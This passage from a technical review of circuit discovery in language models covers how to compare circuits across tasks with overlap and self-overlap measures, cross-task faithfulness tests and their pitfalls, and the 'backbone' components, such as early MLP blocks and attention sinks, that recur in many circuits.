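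The method separated different tasks perfectly. Within tasks, it mostly kept the variants in the seven failed pairs apart, but their circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four pairs. Splitting the examples at random produced a division of labour in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The tests within tasks also required giving the method the correct number of groups, which researchers would not normally know in advance. The paper therefore treats the groups as hypotheses to test. Circuits found from smaller groups are noisier, so each group would need its own self-overlap figure.

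### Another method or another corrupted prompt

The choice of settings within one family of methods can matter as much as the data. Méloux and colleagues found circuits for year completion in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct under seven settings and compared each with the median circuit of the set. The median circuit has 28 edges. It comes from EAP-IG with scores summed across examples and with average activations in place of corrupted ones. The table shows the other six. (The numbers of shared edges follow from the circuit sizes and the IoUs.)

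| Changes from the median circuit's settings | Edges | Shared edges | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted activations | 16 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Corrupted activations; gradients only at the clean and corrupted prompts | 16 | 13 | 0.42 |
| Corrupted activations; plain EAP | 23 | 15 | 0.42 |
| A separate average activation for each token position | 33 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted activations; gradients along a path between activations instead of embeddings | 17 | 4 | 0.10 |
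| Corrupted activations; median score across examples | 10 | 3 | 0.09 |

The 16-edge circuit in the first row lies entirely inside the median circuit, so its IoU of 0.57 reflects only the difference in size. The last two circuits differ from the median circuit in more than size. Both disagree with the model on about 20% of examples, as the median circuit does, so there is no reason to reject them on faithfulness.

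The methods tend to choose from the same small set of edges. When the researchers varied several settings at once for year completion in GPT-2 small, all 330 circuits together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. But very few edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits (seven according to the paper's text, four according to its list of the most frequent edges).

EAP-IG and RelP differ more fundamentally. Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' component scores on the same example. The correlation was higher in the Llama models (0.39 to 0.61) than in the Gemma models (0.13 to 0.42). Even in the Llama models, the two methods' circuits for a given task had IoUs of only 0.15 to 0.45.

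The methods also favour different types of component. EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, but RelP's IOI circuit in the base model is 81% attention heads.

This disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either method is wrong. As Li and Subramani used it, RelP estimates the effect of restoring a component's clean activation while the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, restoring one in a corrupted run has a large effect, but corrupting one in a clean run has none. A method's score for these heads therefore depends on where between the two prompts it takes its gradients.

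Changing the corrupted prompt can alter the circuit even if the method stays the same. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small instead of using a corrupted prompt. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, so no single circuit held for both small and large disturbances.

### Comparing circuits from different papers

Low overlap between two papers' circuits is weak evidence that their tasks differ. If one paper used EAP-IG and the other RelP, an IoU of about 0.2 would be normal even for the same task.

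Two papers can also use the same label for different tasks. For IOI, Li and Subramani swap the two names in the corrupted prompt, while the data-driven study replaces the repeated name with a third one, which leaves no way to choose between the original two. Swapping the names mainly reveals the components that identify which name is repeated, while replacing one with a third also reveals components that detect whether any name is repeated.

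The best way to compare circuits from two papers is to find both again with the same method and the same style of corruption. If that would take too much time or compute, a task that both papers study can help. Suppose each paper reports an IOI circuit for the same model, and the two circuits have an IoU of 0.25. An IoU of 0.22 between one paper's addition circuit and the other's agreement circuit would then be close to the most one could expect.

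High overlap is more informative when the circuits come from different methods. If EAP-IG selects nearly every MLP block in Gemma regardless of the task, two EAP-IG circuits will overlap for that reason alone. RelP tends to select different components, so overlap between an EAP-IG circuit and a RelP circuit is harder to explain this way.

### Reporting cross-task overlap with self-overlap

A simple procedure gives all the figures needed to compare tasks A and B:

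1. Split each task's examples at random into two halves.
2. Find a circuit from each half, with the same method, style of corruption and number of units throughout.
3. Compute the IoU between the two A circuits, the IoU between the two B circuits, and the average of the four IoUs between an A circuit and a B circuit.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and report the average and range of all three figures.

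Each half should contain the same number of examples for both tasks. Comparing a cross-task IoU from the full datasets with self-overlaps from halves would be unfair, because the circuits from halves are noisier.

Comparing random halves of a task's data accounts only for sampling noise, but two tasks nearly always differ in wording as well. Before claiming that the tasks use different mechanisms, researchers should also compare halves that use different templates. If the cross-task IoU is no lower than the self-overlap between templates, wording alone may explain the difference between the tasks' circuits.

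Suppose the cross-task IoU is 0.30 and the self-overlaps are 0.40 and 0.50. Dividing 0.30 by the geometric mean of the self-overlaps, $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.50} = 0.45$, gives 0.67. The two tasks' circuits overlap about two thirds as much as repeated circuits for a single task do, which means much of the apparent difference is noise. If both self-overlaps are 0.90 instead, the ratio is 0.33. The method finds almost the same circuit each time, so the low cross-task IoU reflects a real difference between the circuits.

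The idea comes from the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between two quantities, so Spearman divided that correlation by the square root of the product of the quantities' reliabilities. A quantity's reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of it. The correction assumes that the repeated measurements are equally accurate, and that their errors are random and unrelated to each other and to the true values.

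IoU is not a correlation, so the ratio of IoUs is only a rough guide. Counts of shared units have a clearer interpretation. Let $p_i^A$ be the probability that unit $i$ enters a circuit for task A when researchers draw a new sample, and let $n_{AB}$ be the average number of units that an A circuit shares with a B circuit. If the samples are independent, then on average

$$\frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_{AA}\, n_{BB}}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i^A p_i^B}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i^A)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i^B)^2}}$$

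The right-hand side is the cosine similarity between the two tasks' selection probabilities. It is 1 if every unit has the same probability in both tasks and 0 if no unit has a nonzero probability in both. For circuits of 1,000 edges, a between-task IoU of 0.30 corresponds to 462 shared edges, and self-overlap IoUs of 0.40 and 0.50 correspond to 571 and 667, which gives a ratio of 0.75. If both self-overlaps are 0.90 instead, the ratio is 0.49. These two ratios differ less than the ones computed directly from IoUs, but in the same direction.

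Three conditions affect what the ratio means:

- The method should have no strong preference for certain units regardless of the task. Such a preference is the same in every run, so the ratio counts it as real overlap between the tasks.
- Chance overlap should be small. If it isn't, researchers can subtract the number of shared units expected by chance from all three counts. With a uniform null model, this turns the cosine similarity into an ordinary correlation.
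- The cross-task and self-overlap comparisons must vary the same things. Dividing Li and Subramani's cross-task IoU of 0.56 by the IoU of 0.23 between methods would give an impossible 2.4, because only the second comparison changes the method. The right figure to set against 0.23 would be the IoU between one task's EAP-IG circuit and another task's RelP circuit.

Very low self-overlap makes the ratio unreliable. If two 100-edge circuits for the same task share only 5 edges, and two circuits for different tasks also share 5, the ratio is 1. Two more shared edges between the tasks would raise it to 1.4. When self-overlap is this low, researchers should collect more examples or switch to a coarser unit before comparing the tasks.

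## Testing whether overlapping circuits can do each other's work

Two circuits can share most of their parts without being interchangeable. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues found an EAP circuit that included 90% of the hand-made circuit's nodes but was unfaithful. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped with the circuit from exact patching more than EAP-IG's did. It still performed poorly, probably because it lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block.

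A more direct test is to run one task on another task's circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains. This is the circuit's cross-task faithfulness.

### Running a task on a borrowed circuit

To test task B's circuit on task A:

1. Run the whole model on A's clean prompts and record the average metric, $b$.
2. Run it on A's corrupted prompts, record the average metric, $b'$, and save the output of every node.
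3. Run the clean prompts again, but give every edge outside B's circuit its value from step 2. Record the average metric, $m_B$.
4. Repeat step 3 with A's own circuit to get $m_A$.

The test uses only the mask from task B, which is the list of edges to leave alone. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) stress in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that no activations from B enter the test, because both the clean and corrupted runs use A's prompts.

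The faithfulness of B's circuit on A is $(m_B - b')/(b - b')$. A's own circuit is rarely perfect, so researchers usually divide this by the faithfulness of A's own circuit:

$$T_{B \to A} = \frac{(m_B - b')/(b - b')}{(m_A - b')/(b - b')} = \frac{m_B - b'}{m_A - b'}$$

A score of 1 means the borrowed circuit does as well as A's own, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. The full model's clean score cancels out, so the denominator is how far A's own circuit improves on the corrupted run.

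The rest of the model still contributes in this test. On the agreement task, the corrupted edges carry the information that a verb comes next, so the borrowed circuit only has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural. Good transfer therefore shows only that B's edges can carry the difference between A's two prompts. They may not be able to do everything A requires.

### Why the score can mislead

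If A's own circuit is weak, the denominator is small and even poor circuits get high scores. One of Kisako and colleagues' tasks is to name the first term to calculate in an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5". In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for this task has a faithfulness of 0.24. A circuit for naming a word's category, such as "flower" for roses, reaches 0.26 on the same arithmetic task. Dividing 0.26 by 0.24 gives the category circuit a score of 1.08, although neither circuit recovers much of the model's performance.

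A large denominator has the opposite effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the agreement circuit has a faithfulness of 1.60 on its own task, so it outperforms the full model. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" reaches 0.94 on agreement, close to the full model, but dividing by 1.60 lowers its score to 0.59.

Scores can also fall below zero, when a circuit taken from another task does worse than the corrupted run. The arithmetic-parsing circuit in Gemma 2 2B has a faithfulness of −0.21 on the agreement task. These scores are not percentages of a task solved, and Kisako and colleagues advise checking the undivided faithfulness and the raw metric before claiming transfer.

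The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Hanna and colleagues average the metric over all prompts and then divide, while Kisako and colleagues' formula divides for each prompt and then averages. Suppose the gap between clean and corrupted scores is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a circuit recovers 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The first method gives 2.5/4.1 = 0.61. The second gives (0.5 + 5)/2 = 2.75, almost entirely because of the second prompt's small gap.

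Finally, the division raises the score of a circuit that performs at chance. On the agreement task, a circuit with no preference between singular and plural verbs has a faithfulness of 0.5. If the task's own circuit just reaches 0.85, the chance-level circuit gets 0.5/0.85, or 0.59.

### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

The argument that overlap cannot replace this test comes from Hanna and colleagues' 2024 study. They began with six tasks but worried that none of the circuits would transfer, which would leave nothing for overlap to predict, so they added two variants of year completion and a reversed version of the capital-city task.

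The table gives GPT-2 small's average score on each task. The last column, calculated from those scores, is the faithfulness of a circuit that favours neither the right answers nor the wrong ones.

| Task | What the model does | Clean | Corrupted | Faithfulness with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Names the person who receives something | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Gender-Bias | Chooses the stereotyped pronoun for a profession | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 |
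| Greater-Than | Completes a span of years with a later year | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| Greater-Than (Price) | Completes a price range with a higher price | 0.65 | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Greater-Than (Sequence) | Continues a rising list of numbers | 0.90 | −0.75 | 0.45 |
| Capital-Country | Names the country of a capital | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
| Country-Capital | Names the capital of a country | 6.78 | −6.86 | 0.50 |
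| Agreement | Chooses a verb that agrees with its subject | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Hypernymy | Names the category of a word | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 |

(IOI, Gender-Bias and the two capital tasks use differences in logits, and the others use differences in probability.)

Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on every other task. They used the same circuits whose node and edge IoUs were described earlier. Each circuit was at least 85% faithful and was found by exact patching or by EAP-IG with KL divergence as the metric.

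The circuits for the three Greater-Than tasks had unusually high overlap with one another, with node IoUs of at least 0.6 and edge IoUs of about 0.4. The circuits for the two capital tasks also had unusually high node and edge overlap. Cross-task faithfulness was high within these same two groups and close to zero for most other pairs.

Overlap and transfer were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Node IoU alone explained 74% of the variance in transfer, and adding edge IoU didn't raise that figure.

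But the correlation is little help in judging pairs whose relationship isn't already obvious. Nine tasks give 72 directed pairs, of which eight are between Greater-Than variants or between the two capital tasks. A few pairs with high overlap and high transfer are enough to produce a high correlation when many other pairs have little of either. The 72 results also come from only nine circuits, so they are far from independent.

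Hanna and colleagues make a similar point about pairs with moderate overlap. Hypernymy and Capital-Country have a node IoU of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit scores 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit scores only 0.20 on Hypernymy. IoU is the same in both directions, so a prediction based on it alone must be too. The best single prediction, about 0.4, would be off by about 0.2 each way. The price and sequence versions of Greater-Than have a similar node IoU, 0.64, but their circuits transfer well in both directions.

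The asymmetry is less impressive in the raw scores. If Capital-Country's own circuit has a faithfulness between 0.85 and 1, a divided score of 0.61 means the Hypernymy circuit gives the right country an advantage of between −0.1 and 1.1 logits, compared with 6.12 for the full model. On Hypernymy, the Capital-Country circuit gives a probability difference of about −0.02, while the full model gives 0.21.

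With either borrowed circuit, GPT-2 therefore scores the right and wrong answers almost equally. The Hypernymy circuit cancels most of the corrupted prompt's bias towards the wrong country, but there is little sign that it retrieves the right one. Much of the gap between 0.61 and 0.20 comes from the difference between the corrupted baselines. The broader argument still holds, because the two Greater-Than tasks have similar overlap and much better transfer.

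### Circuit size and the direction of transfer

Hanna and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size. The Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, so it is more likely to include what another task needs. In the extreme case, a circuit that contains the whole model has a faithfulness of 1 on every task.

They also report that the Hypernymy circuit is moderately faithful on agreement and Gender-Bias. But a circuit with no preference between right and wrong answers would score 0.50 on agreement and 0.79 on Gender-Bias, so a circuit can score moderately on these tasks without favouring the right answers.

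If size explains the asymmetry, directed recall should predict transfer better than IoU, because recall measures how much of one circuit the other contains. Hanna and colleagues tested this for both nodes and edges. Recall showed that the Hypernymy circuit covers much of the others, but it also suggested similarities that the transfer test did not confirm, such as between Hypernymy and the Greater-Than tasks. Recall gives every edge the same weight, so it can be high even when one circuit lacks an edge that the other needs to work.

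Later work shows that differences in circuit size can't fully explain why transfer sometimes works in only one direction. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, every circuit contains the top 5% of edges, yet 86 of 136 pairs transfer in only one direction. Two circuits of the same size have equal recall in both directions, so recall cannot predict in which direction transfer will work.

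Kisako and colleagues also fixed circuit size at 2.5% of edges. In Qwen3-4B, their agreement circuit scores 0.59 on choosing a gendered pronoun, while the pronoun circuit scores 0.08 on agreement.

### Evidence from larger models

Hanna and colleagues repeated their comparison of discovery methods on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, but they did not repeat the overlap test. More recent studies provide the best evidence on whether their conclusion holds in larger models.

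In the data-driven study, overlap carries some information about transfer. When Qwen2.5-7B has to name the object in one of eight boxes, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list have edge IoUs of 0.60 to 0.76. The IoU falls steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and last positions, and transfer weakens in the same way. Across all 136 pairs, the median IoU is lowest, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that fail to transfer in both directions. But pairs that transfer in both directions and pairs that transfer in only one have almost the same median, so a moderate IoU can't distinguish between them, as in GPT-2 small.

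The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about a whole set of tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compared ten tasks in five larger models. The circuits for grammatical tasks did not overlap especially heavily with each other, so overlap provided no evidence of a single language network. But these circuits performed other grammatical tasks better than tasks such as reasoning or factual recall.

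Kisako and colleagues also found that IoUs were generally low and that transfer showed the differences between tasks more clearly than IoU did. They suggest that a small set of edges accounts for much of the performance on several tasks, so an edge count gives those edges too little weight.

### Transfer without a shared mechanism

A circuit can transfer because it contains a separate mechanism for each task, as the earlier circuit for a mixture of IOI and sequence completion does. The data-driven study also mixed addition with entity binding (the boxes task) in Llama 3.1 8B.

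| Circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixture circuit works on both tasks, although it is no larger than the others, at 5% of edges. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

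Two circuits may need little overlap to be equally faithful on a task. The mixture circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, for an IoU of 0.27, yet it is just as faithful on addition. The other 57% are evidently dispensable, at least when different edges replace them.

The same thing could happen by accident if a dataset labelled as one task includes prompts that rely on a second mechanism. The circuit found on that dataset would then transfer to tasks that use the second mechanism, even if most of the dataset's prompts have nothing in common with those tasks.

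Fixed-size circuits add another risk, because a simple task may need far fewer edges than the cutoff allows. Kisako and colleagues found signs of this with a spelling-out task, in which the model must write "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spelling-out circuit had a faithfulness of 0.41 on the calculation, compared with 0.58 for the calculation's own circuit. In Qwen3-8B, transfer fell when they replaced fixed-size circuits with the smallest ones that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, especially for the spelling-out tasks. Kisako and colleagues think the larger circuits had included edges unrelated to spelling out the expression.

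Researchers should measure how well a circuit transfers to another task at several circuit sizes, including the smallest that works on the original task. If only much larger circuits transfer, the extra edges are a more likely explanation than a shared mechanism.

Failed transfer doesn't prove that two tasks use different mechanisms either. Chen and colleagues, who found the two accurate IOI circuits with few edges in common, criticise the common assumption that each function in a network has a unique or nearly unique privileged mechanism. If a model has several mechanisms that would each suffice for both tasks, a discovery method may pick one for task A and another for task B.

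### Running only the shared edges

One way to test whether transfer depends on the parts two circuits share is to remove everything else. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues did this with CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Edge Pruning is a mask-learning method.

The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One circuit came from prompts with an instruction, and the other from few-shot prompts with three solved examples. The table gives the accuracy of each circuit on both kinds of prompt.

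| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared edges only | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, and the IoU is 0.35. Two random circuits of these sizes would share 0.4 edges on average.

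The shared edges account for most of the transfer. When prompted with an instruction, the few-shot circuit is 75.75% accurate, and removing its 811 edges that are not in the instruction circuit lowers accuracy by only 3.25 percentage points. When prompted with examples, the instruction circuit loses 6.25 points after its 388 unshared edges are removed. If the transfer had relied mainly on parts found in only one circuit, as it could with a mixture circuit, the losses should have been much larger.

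Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains a large part of the performance in both settings, but not all of it. When the prompt includes examples, the shared edges are 19 points less accurate than the few-shot circuit, so that circuit must contain other parts that matter.

The comparison lacks a control of the same size. Testing random sets of 653 edges from either circuit would show whether the shared edges are special or whether the circuits can lose many edges without much harm. The experiment also compares two ways of prompting one task, so it is evidence that the mechanism still works when the prompt format changes, not that different tasks share it.

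A poor result from this test is harder to interpret than a good one, because a path works only if all of its edges are in the intersection. If two circuits send a signal through the same five nodes but reach the logits by different final edges, they share almost the entire path, yet their intersection has no route to the output and scores zero. Pruning the intersection before running it reveals this problem, because the path disappears.

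### How the ablation affects the result

Every transfer score depends on what replaces the activations outside the borrowed circuit. With corrupted activations, the rest of the model pushes towards a particular wrong answer, which the circuit has to overcome. Average activations mostly remove information about the answer. On a task with three equally common answers, a useless circuit would get about a third of the prompts right with average activations, but might get none right with corrupted ones.

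The choice between corrupted and average activations could change the Hypernymy result. On Capital-Country, the corrupted run favours the wrong country by 6.72 logits, so a circuit can raise its score a lot just by cancelling that preference. With average activations, the baseline would probably be closer to zero, and a high score would require the circuit to favour the right country. Hanna and colleagues expected averages to give similar results, but they tested only corrupted activations.

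Zero ablation is a harsher test because it also removes information that the clean and corrupted prompts share. A circuit found by contrasting those prompts may leave out the components that carry this information, so it could fail even on its own task. In that case, we couldn't infer from its failure on another task whether the mechanisms differ.

The result also depends on whether researchers ablate whole heads or individual edges. The hand-made IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference when researchers replace the outputs of all heads outside it, but close to 150% when they replace every edge outside it. Replacing only head outputs leaves all connections between the circuit's heads intact, including those outside the proposed mechanism.

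Ablating heads rather than edges can hide a real difference when testing transfer between tasks. In the earlier example with three heads, both circuits contained every head but had only two of their seven edges in common. A test that ablates the heads outside a circuit would have nothing to remove, so each circuit would appear to transfer perfectly to the other task. Only a test that ablates edges could show whether the two sets of edges are interchangeable.

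## Which parts appear in every circuit, and why

Some components and edges, called the model's backbone, appear in the circuits of almost any task, which raises the overlap between almost any two circuits. If two circuits share 20 components, it matters how many of those would also be in the circuit for an unrelated task. The backbone usually runs the whole depth of the model, from early layers that turn tokens into usable representations to late layers that turn the result into a prediction.

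### The first MLP block and the assembly of words

The best-documented backbone part in GPT-2 small is the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which Hanna and colleagues describe as often crucial. Leaving this edge out of the circuit does so much damage because the first MLP block then receives the embedding of the corrupted token during the faithfulness test. On "The keys on the cabinet", the block processes "key" instead of "keys", so every later component that relies on its output gets a singular noun, however good the rest of the circuit is.

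Experiments on whole layers suggest why so many components rely on that output. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then measured the effect on next-token predictions. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic and made their predictions very uncertain. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding. This is almost literally true of the first MLP block in Pythia, which sees only the current token because attention and MLP run in parallel. In GPT-2, the block also receives the output of the first layer's heads.

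Most of the evidence on this edge comes from GPT-2 small. EAP's complete failure on agreement did not recur when Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, but they did not try very small circuits in those models.

Tokenizers split uncommon words into pieces, so "unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness". Early layers also combine these pieces into a representation of the whole word, usually at its last token, in a process called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

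Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for whole-word representations in several models. Their main results are for Llama 2 7B:

- **Real and invented words.** They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A simple classifier could barely tell the two apart from the last token's activations in the first layers, but was 89% accurate at layer 13. With the second-to-last token, accuracy reached only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete.
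- **Split words.** They broke one-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, the last piece's representation was closest to the embedding of the original word in more than 80% of cases. For words with typos, the figure was about 40%.
- **Words that always take several tokens.** They inserted the last token's representation into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With representations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 23% of words, no layer worked.

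Attention heads and MLP blocks both seem to help combine the pieces of a split word. In layers 1 and 2, the word's last token attends more to the earlier pieces. For 85% of words, an MLP block then adds a signal for the whole word before the full representation emerges.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to locate the process more exactly, and found two stages within layer 1 of Llama 2 7B. The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families. The stages took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position embeddings, which most current models use, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Kaplan and colleagues had found layers 5 to 15, probably because they measured when the result becomes readable, whereas patching locates where the pieces come together.

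Detokenization will be prominent in a circuit only if the clean and corrupted prompts differ in a word with several tokens, so tasks built on one-token names could miss it. These studies also did not check whether the components that assemble words are the same ones that recur in task circuits, so the evidence for a connection is their similar depth and function.

### Middle layers and attention sinks

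Lad and colleagues describe the model's next layers as building features from context, with little progress towards a prediction. Some heads in these layers mainly move information. *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls such components passthrough nodes because they pass features on with little change. Its examples from the IOI circuit are the previous-token heads, which record which token came before, and the S-inhibition heads, which send information about the repeated name to later heads. It finds similar roles in the circuits of other tasks. But a recurring role raises the overlap between two circuits only if the same head plays it in both.

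Attention sink heads can also recur across circuits. A head's attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so it has to attend somewhere even when no token has useful information. A sink puts most of its attention on the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text.

Sinks are surprising to find in a circuit, because the token they mostly attend to often carries no difference between the two runs. The first token cannot receive information from later ones, so when both prompts begin with the same marker, a head attending to it reads the same vector in both runs. A sink can then get a high score only from the attention it gives to other tokens, or from a change in how much it gives to the first one. For example, a head that puts 90% of its attention on the marker in the corrupted run and 50% in the clean run is a sink in both, but its output may differ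 a great deal.

### The last layers

From about the halfway point, the residual stream begins to resemble the final prediction. Lad and colleagues found neurons there that raise the probabilities of particular tokens and others that suppress tokens. The suppressing neurons outnumber the promoting ones near the end. The size of the MLP blocks' output also grows with depth and peaks in the final layers in all 11 models they measured. Late blocks are therefore probably part of a backbone, since every task's answer has to reach the logits.

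Some final-layer neurons regulate how confident the prediction is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two types. Entropy neurons, such as neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, change how widely the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. Token frequency neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in text. This affects confidence because a less certain model tends to make predictions closer to those frequencies.

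Whether such neurons affect a circuit depends partly on the metric. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 4 and the wrong one has a logit of 2, and a neuron adds 1 to the logits of all common words, including both answers. The difference between the answers is still 2, so the neuron scores zero on a logit-difference metric. But rare words lose probability, so the log-probability of the right answer rises. Li and Subramani used log-probability as their metric, which can add components to the circuit that affect confidence without favouring either answer.

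Other late components put the answer in the requested format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared two circuits in Gemma-3-12B for judging whether a sentence is acceptable, one for giving a rating from 1 to 5 and one for giving a verdict in words. Most of the 17 heads analysed served a single format, with 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the verdict circuit. The other 3 were in both. The strongest shared heads were in the last three layers, so a late head can serve both formats.

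### Why discovery methods select generic parts

Some components appear in every circuit because of how components are scored. A component gets no score if it behaves identically on the clean and corrupted prompts, but it can do the same job on both and still produce different outputs. For example, the first MLP block processes every token with the same weights, but its output for "keys" differs from its output for "key". In any task, the information that distinguishes the two prompts has to enter through the early layers, travel to the last position and reach the logits. Components on this route can score highly without doing anything specific to the task.

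A backbone found by attribution also leaves out some parts that every task needs, such as anything the model computes at an unchanged first token. Lad and colleagues can detect this dependence because they remove a whole layer instead of replacing its activations with those from a similar prompt.

Treating each MLP block as a single node favours it over attention heads, because a block in Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons and roughly 70 times as many weights as a head. Since the block's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, its attribution score is the sum of their scores. If every neuron scored 0.001, the block would score 8.2 and rank above a head that scores 5, even though the head's score is 5,000 times that of any single neuron. In practice, positive and negative scores partly cancel, but a block can still rank highly without containing any important neuron. Any change to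 the residual stream at a position also enters the MLP block there, but it may have little effect on a head that attends elsewhere.

The results fit this explanation. MLP blocks make up only 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to keep the top 1% of components, which is seven per example, 4.4 to 6.6 of the seven were MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. The judge study found a similar imbalance with a position-specific edge method. Across its five models, the rating and classification circuits shared a total of 26 MLP blocks and 4 attention heads.

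The search procedure also biases which nodes appear. Hanna and colleagues' greedy algorithm grows each circuit backwards from the logits, so very small circuits tend to include late nodes. As a circuit grows, early nodes become more likely to join because they have more outgoing edges. The first MLP block in GPT-2 small has 408 outgoing edges, while the last has one. Li and Subramani ranked components directly, so neither effect applies to their circuits.

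Which components belong to the backbone can also depend on the attribution method. EAP-IG selects more components from early layers than RelP does. One possible reason is that RelP, as Li and Subramani applied it, halves the signal each time it passes backwards through the multiplication inside an MLP block. This would reduce the credit that early components get for effects that run through later blocks. The difference between the methods is large in Gemma 2 2B, where two EAP-IG circuits at the 10% cutoff share 19 to 21 components on average and two RelP circuits share 8 to 13.

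### The 17 common components in Llama 3.2 3B

Li and Subramani looked for components that appear in the circuits for all six of their tasks in Llama 3.2 3B. They used EAP-IG with a 10% cutoff and a consensus threshold of 50%, which gives circuits of roughly 55 to 62 components. The six circuits share 17 components: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and 3 of its 672 attention heads.

To see what the three heads do, the researchers ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each head attends from the final position. The table gives the average share of attention. L4H10 means head 10 in layer 4.

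| Head | Beginning-of-text token | Body of the prompt | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76.2% | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| L9H21 | 42.0% | 38.9% | 13.7% |
| L15H18 | 14.4% | 73.7% | 2.0% |

(Other tokens receive the rest.)

L4H10 is an attention sink, with 7.9 times as much attention on the first token as on the body of the prompt. L15H18 gives the body of the prompt more attention than 99.9% of the 672 heads do, effectively ranking first. It also tends to attend to the tokens that matter, with 34% of its attention on the digits in Addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean Logic and 47% on the names in IOI. L9H21 divides its attention between the first token and the body of the prompt. On the three multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

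L15H18 is a good example of a generic component that attribution would select. It attends to the digits in Addition and the names in IOI, which are the tokens that the corrupted prompts change. A head that carries information about those tokens to the final position would score highly on both tasks, even if it contributes nothing to the arithmetic or to the choice between names.

The evidence for L4H10 is harder to interpret. Li and Subramani measured attention only from the final position, but a component's score is a sum over all positions, so the head may have entered the circuits because of what it does earlier in the prompt. Attention weights also show where a head attends, but not what information it passes on or whether the task needs that information.

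The case study leaves the 14 MLP blocks unexplained. Li and Subramani suggest that such blocks may store knowledge, turn tokens into useful representations or adjust information about position, but did not test these ideas.

### How to find a backbone

The same approach works for any model:

1. Choose tasks that differ in content, answer format and type of corruption.
2. Find a circuit for each task with the same method, unit and cutoff.
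3. For each unit, calculate the share of circuits that contain it.
4. Plot how many units appear in none of the circuits, in one, in two and so on, with separate plots for heads and MLP blocks.
5. Compare the plots with what random circuits of the same sizes would give.

Step 3 is the consensus calculation from earlier, applied to tasks instead of examples.

For Llama 3.2 3B, the published circuit sizes are enough to work out the chance distribution. The six circuits contain about 29 to 46 heads each. Addition's circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, and the others have about 16 to 21. If each circuit were a random draw with the same mix of heads and blocks, the expected numbers would be:

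| Number of circuits that contain the unit | Heads expected | MLP blocks expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 472 | 0 |
| 1 | 172 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 26 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | Less than 0.01 | 9.0 |
| 6 | Less than 0.01 | 3.3 |

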